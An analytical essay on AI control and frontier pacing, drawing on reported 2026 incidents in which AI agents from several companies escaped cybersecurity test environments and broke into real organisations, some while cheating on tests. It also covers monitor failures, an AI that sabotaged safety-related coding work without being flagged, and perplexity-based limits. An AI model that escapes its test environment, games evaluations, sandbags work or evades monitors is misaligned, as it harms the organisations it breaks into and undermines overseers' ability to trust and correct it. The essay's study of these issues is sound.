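Cappelen and colleagues mention in passing that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the creation of dangerous AI. Control could speed this up more directly. A company might leave its newest AI switched off if it suspected the AI of scheming and had no safe way to use it. Control would let the company put that AI to work, perhaps on building the next one. A commenter on Kulveit's post read an OpenAI policy statement as reserving the right to do something similar, by using models OpenAI knew to be misaligned for alignment research, under restrictions.

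Greenblatt and Shlegeris address part of this objection by asking developers for restraint. In his reply to Kulveit, Greenblatt hoped control measures could prolong the period in which people have scheming AIs under control until something good can happen. Having no control measures could also bring superintelligence sooner, if an AI escaped and set off the rush that Shlegeris worries about.

Redwood's work on companies that keep using an AI they know is scheming suggests another answer. If a company would run the AI anyway, dropping control measures would leave the AI uncontrolled without slowing the company down. The objection applies to more cautious companies, which would have stopped using the AI without control measures.

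Suppose such a company uses controlled AI to triple the speed of both its safety and capability research. By the time it reaches control's limit, it will have done the same amount of safety research as it would have without the speedup, but governments will have had only a third of the time to react. The company could avoid this by using the AI mostly for safety research, but control doesn't require it to.

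OpenAI's response to its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how safeguards can both delay AI development and allow it to continue. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It described considerable costs and delays, but said some research was slowly resuming under the new controls. Whether those controls speed up AI development overall depends on how long OpenAI would have stayed paused without them.

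### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

The Hugging Face attack was the best known of several incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test. About 700 agents worked together, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research who examined the attack.

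Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations in separate tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors that left the models with internet access, whereas an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment on its own. Google's models also had internet access by mistake.

These incidents are a useful test of Kulveit's argument because the companies had left off many of the safeguards they normally use with released models. They did this to measure what the models could do, and relied on isolating the tests from the outside world.

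The Anthropic incidents partly support Greenblatt. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Without these searches, the public might never have heard of any of the four.

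But Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. A real accident led a second company to look for evidence already in its files, and Kulveit thinks control could prevent this kind of effect.

Better safeguards might well have prevented that accident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. But the warning would have stayed inside OpenAI, at least at first, and the company had already handled an earlier warning badly. An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know the full significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI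 now accepts that it should have responded more quickly to some early signs.

Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, caught the less worrying incidents but missed the one that concerned Anthropic most. A developer that relied only on the second set would have a safeguard rather like Kulveit's dam.

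### What the companies disclosed

Google came closest to making the statement Kulveit had predicted 18 months earlier. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this publicly only in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google also said it had notified the companies and that the break-ins had caused them no harm. Because the model, by Google's account, stopped by itself once it identified the systems as real, the case is better evidence of what companies choose to disclose than of what control prevents.

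Anthropic was more open, but its first account was too favourable to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned. It said they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. It published a transcript of the most worrying incident and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

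OpenAI also let the outside groups METR and Redwood investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. This would make catching an AI misbehaving more useful as a warning, because outsiders wouldn't have to rely on the company's account.

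### What followed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It paused some training, tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the problem, and later added tests for the behaviour to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that changes in training explained part of the improvement, but could not identify a single root cause of the behaviour.

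On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules for such tests. She cited the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta break-ins as evidence that federal oversight is needed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and Engadget both describe his call as a response to the break-ins, but the break-ins were probably not the only cause. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in early June, before any of these disclosures. A researcher had also just left the company, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.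 The incidents did not persuade everyone. President Trump rejected limits on AI development that month, saying he was more concerned about losing the US lead over China, ETV Bharat reports.

The summer's events fit Kulveit's expectations better than Greenblatt's in one respect. Greenblatt had not expected public accidents, especially deadly ones, until it was too late. These accidents killed nobody, but they were public, and companies changed what they did. But the models seem to have been trying to do well on tests rather than to gain power. Greenblatt's doubts mainly concerned deliberately scheming AIs, and he had allowed that AIs might cause damage in ways that didn't serve a long-term bid for power. Anthropic's searches also produced useful warnings, because the company published what it found.

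Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last clear one, because later AIs could hide their tracks better and companies could fix the problems only superficially. If she is right that AIs will get better at hiding their tracks, leaving them uncontrolled would produce fewer useful warnings as they improved, and any one incident would be more likely to lead to takeover. Kulveit's argument would then be strongest for AIs like those of 2026 and weaker for each later generation.

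## Whether developers will stop at the limit

Greenblatt and Shlegeris said openly that AI control will eventually fail, but this warning protects people only if nearly all developers stop building more capable AI before then. If five companies are each 90% likely to stop, and they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For ten companies it is about 35%. A company that expects a rival to continue has less reason to stop, so without a law or an agreement the real chance could be lower.

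### What Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked for in 2024

In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked AI companies to keep under control every model that could plausibly be scheming, including models used only internally, until there is "an extremely solid argument for alignment". They also asked companies to hold off on wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI could solve the critical problems, which they thought could be decades.

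Using control would slow a company fairly little. One guess is that control takes 10% of a company's resources once AI help has doubled its speed. If output falls in proportion, the company still works about 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI. Stopping at control's limit is a much larger sacrifice, because the company gives up everything the next model would have brought it, and a competitor may not stop.

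Greenblatt and Shlegeris also allowed that a company facing a massive risk from inaction might have to use a model with only one line of defence, such as one it knew to be catastrophically misaligned but had under control. They thought the main reason anyone might need to rush to superintelligence was that somebody else was building it. Any company in a race could claim this exception, so the second request is weak without some way to restrain the others. They suggested that governments could require effective control by law or through an international agreement. They expected control to be a clearer standard than some others, because developers can test what an AI can do.

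### Would control close the gap?

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* doubted that getting useful research out of AI would help much without a pause, because companies would use the same methods to speed up work on superintelligence, perhaps more than they used them for alignment. If alignment research was already going to finish too late, the commenter saw no reason why speeding up both kinds of research would change that. If scheming had been making AIs less useful, fixing that would also increase the profit from building smarter ones.

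Shlegeris replied that this is a general argument against anything that gives developers more options during very rapid AI progress. He didn't think that made it wrong, but he still considered it a good bet to develop methods that let companies get more use from AI at a given level of risk.

Control could favour safety research if scheming AIs would otherwise sabotage it more than capability research. Let fₛ be the fraction of safety research that survives sabotage, and f𝒸 the fraction of capability research that does. Ending the sabotage multiplies the ratio of safety to capability research by

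f𝒸 / fₛ

If 40% of the safety research and 80% of the capability research would have survived, the ratio doubles. If the fractions are equal, the ratio doesn't change, and the commenter's objection stands.

People in the discussion disagreed about which case is more likely. One expected scheming AIs to hold back more on safety research than on capability research. Another answered that an AI with no way to align its own successors might fear them as much as people do, and would then have reason to sabotage capability research. People also noted that capability research has clearer measures of success, which makes poor work harder to hide. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on coding tasks meant for safety research would give a ratio of 1.6. But OpenAI's monitors did not flag it, so OpenAI's kind of control would not have recovered the lost work.

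### The companies' own proposals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He also warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

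*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could build its own successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

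The exemption partly answers the objection about control. For two or three months in each generation, the newest AI would speed up safety research but not capability research. But somebody would have to decide which research counts as safety, and the time gained is modest. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining a year would take about four waits of 90 days, or six of 60. The delays might be shorter, because older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

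Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This promise would let a company carry on while it was unsure whether AI could be safe, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked in 2024 that a company keep its AI under control unless it was sure the AI was aligned. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise the moment to stop. Amodei's proposed law is stricter than his promise, because regulators could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

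On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every leading company should be willing to make this commitment. Their plan to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence also puts the burden of proof on the developer at each threshold. They don't give a number for the first threshold or say who would enforce it.

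Developers' main argument for shared standards is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. The pause is evidence that a leading company can stop temporarily on its own, but weaker evidence that it can stop indefinitely.

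### Checking whether a company has slowed down

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has also acted on its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and set itself a 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research on the next. These waits would add up to a year only after 26 model generations. Amodei presents both steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

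Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that the public cannot audit the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

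Amodei's answer is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, to check whether each company follows the practices it claims to follow. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for committing to this but thinks neither has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Good access matters a great deal to a company that would stop only if its rivals did, because it would otherwise have to take their word that they had stopped.

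### Perplexity as a yardstick

An agreement to stop at some level of capability also needs a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's record as a first step.

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the first stage of its training, called pretraining, improves these predictions. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

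log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Raising e to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training.

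Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports which abilities appeared as the score fell. The perplexities in the table follow from the log-perplexities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
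| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. He chose perplexity because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, however much of the research AI does. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match how quickly pretraining could improve. He largely agrees with the anonymous commenter on Wentworth's post about this.

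The table shows the main difficulty with using perplexity to locate control's limit. Pachocki admits it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If one of them could defeat a company's safeguards, a limit at 0.68 would come too late.

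Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains made after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The unknown floor affects where a series of limits should go. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the error that a better model could still avoid if the floor is 0.60, but only a twentieth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

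### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Most importantly, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

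| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, whose capability score was 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

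Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so perplexity may be a more informative measure now. Mowshowitz considers it highly useful despite its faults.

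The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can manipulate the score once a rule depends on it. The third is that a limit on pretraining could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. He supports this with Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. He warns that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested, so some of the improvement may not be real.

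These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. A rule could stop development when any of several measures reached its limit. Limits of 0.89 on loss and 145 on the capability index would have stopped development of both GPT-4.5 and o3. Kaplan himself prefers a combination of capability tests after full training, direct tests of whether a model can get around monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, evaluators inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build the next.

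Computing power, an older yardstick, has a similar problem. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic called that figure a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. It now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, because better algorithms let companies build more capable models with less computing power.

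### When monitoring is no longer enough

The limit of control depends on how good the overseers are as well as on the AI's capability, so even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't locate it. A more direct rule would require a developer to stop when it can no longer show that its safeguards work.

OpenAI's proposal comes closest to this, because its first threshold would depend on monitoring. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. The limit in Google DeepMind's control roadmap, vastly superintelligent AI, does little to help a developer decide when to stop.

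Kaplan, at Anthropic, accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He still thinks companies can track particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment, by making the monitoring models more capable as the monitored ones improve. That may work if the monitors are loyal, but a stronger monitor is also harder to trust. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes to publish a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in its AI agents' actions. If other companies did the same, outsiders could at least see oversight getting worse.

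A written safety framework is useful only to the extent that the company is willing to follow it. Anthropic has two frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written to satisfy SB 53. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually use. He worries that a determined company could meet the wording of a requirement to report risks without reducing them.

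### Bills in Congress

Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. As of early December 2026, however, no US law gives the government the powers he describes. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
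- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development directly, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current rate, METR's time horizons would double five times in that period.

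Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar saying, in response to Amodei's essay, that the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Their bill, which is not law either, is the closest of the four to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's second request, although that request was only to postpone superintelligence.

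### If other countries don't stop

An American law would not bind developers in China. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could slow down and probably keep the lead that President Trump worries about losing. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies waited longer to release finished models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. But the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the American companies, which is what matters for control. Limits on computing power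 or automated AI research would slow that growth, but the US would lose part of its lead.

Their lead over China limits how long American developers could wait on their own. A lead of six or seven months is less than half of the 15 months in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, and a lead of 14 months is one month short. Their plan would therefore need a larger lead, faster research or an agreement that includes China.
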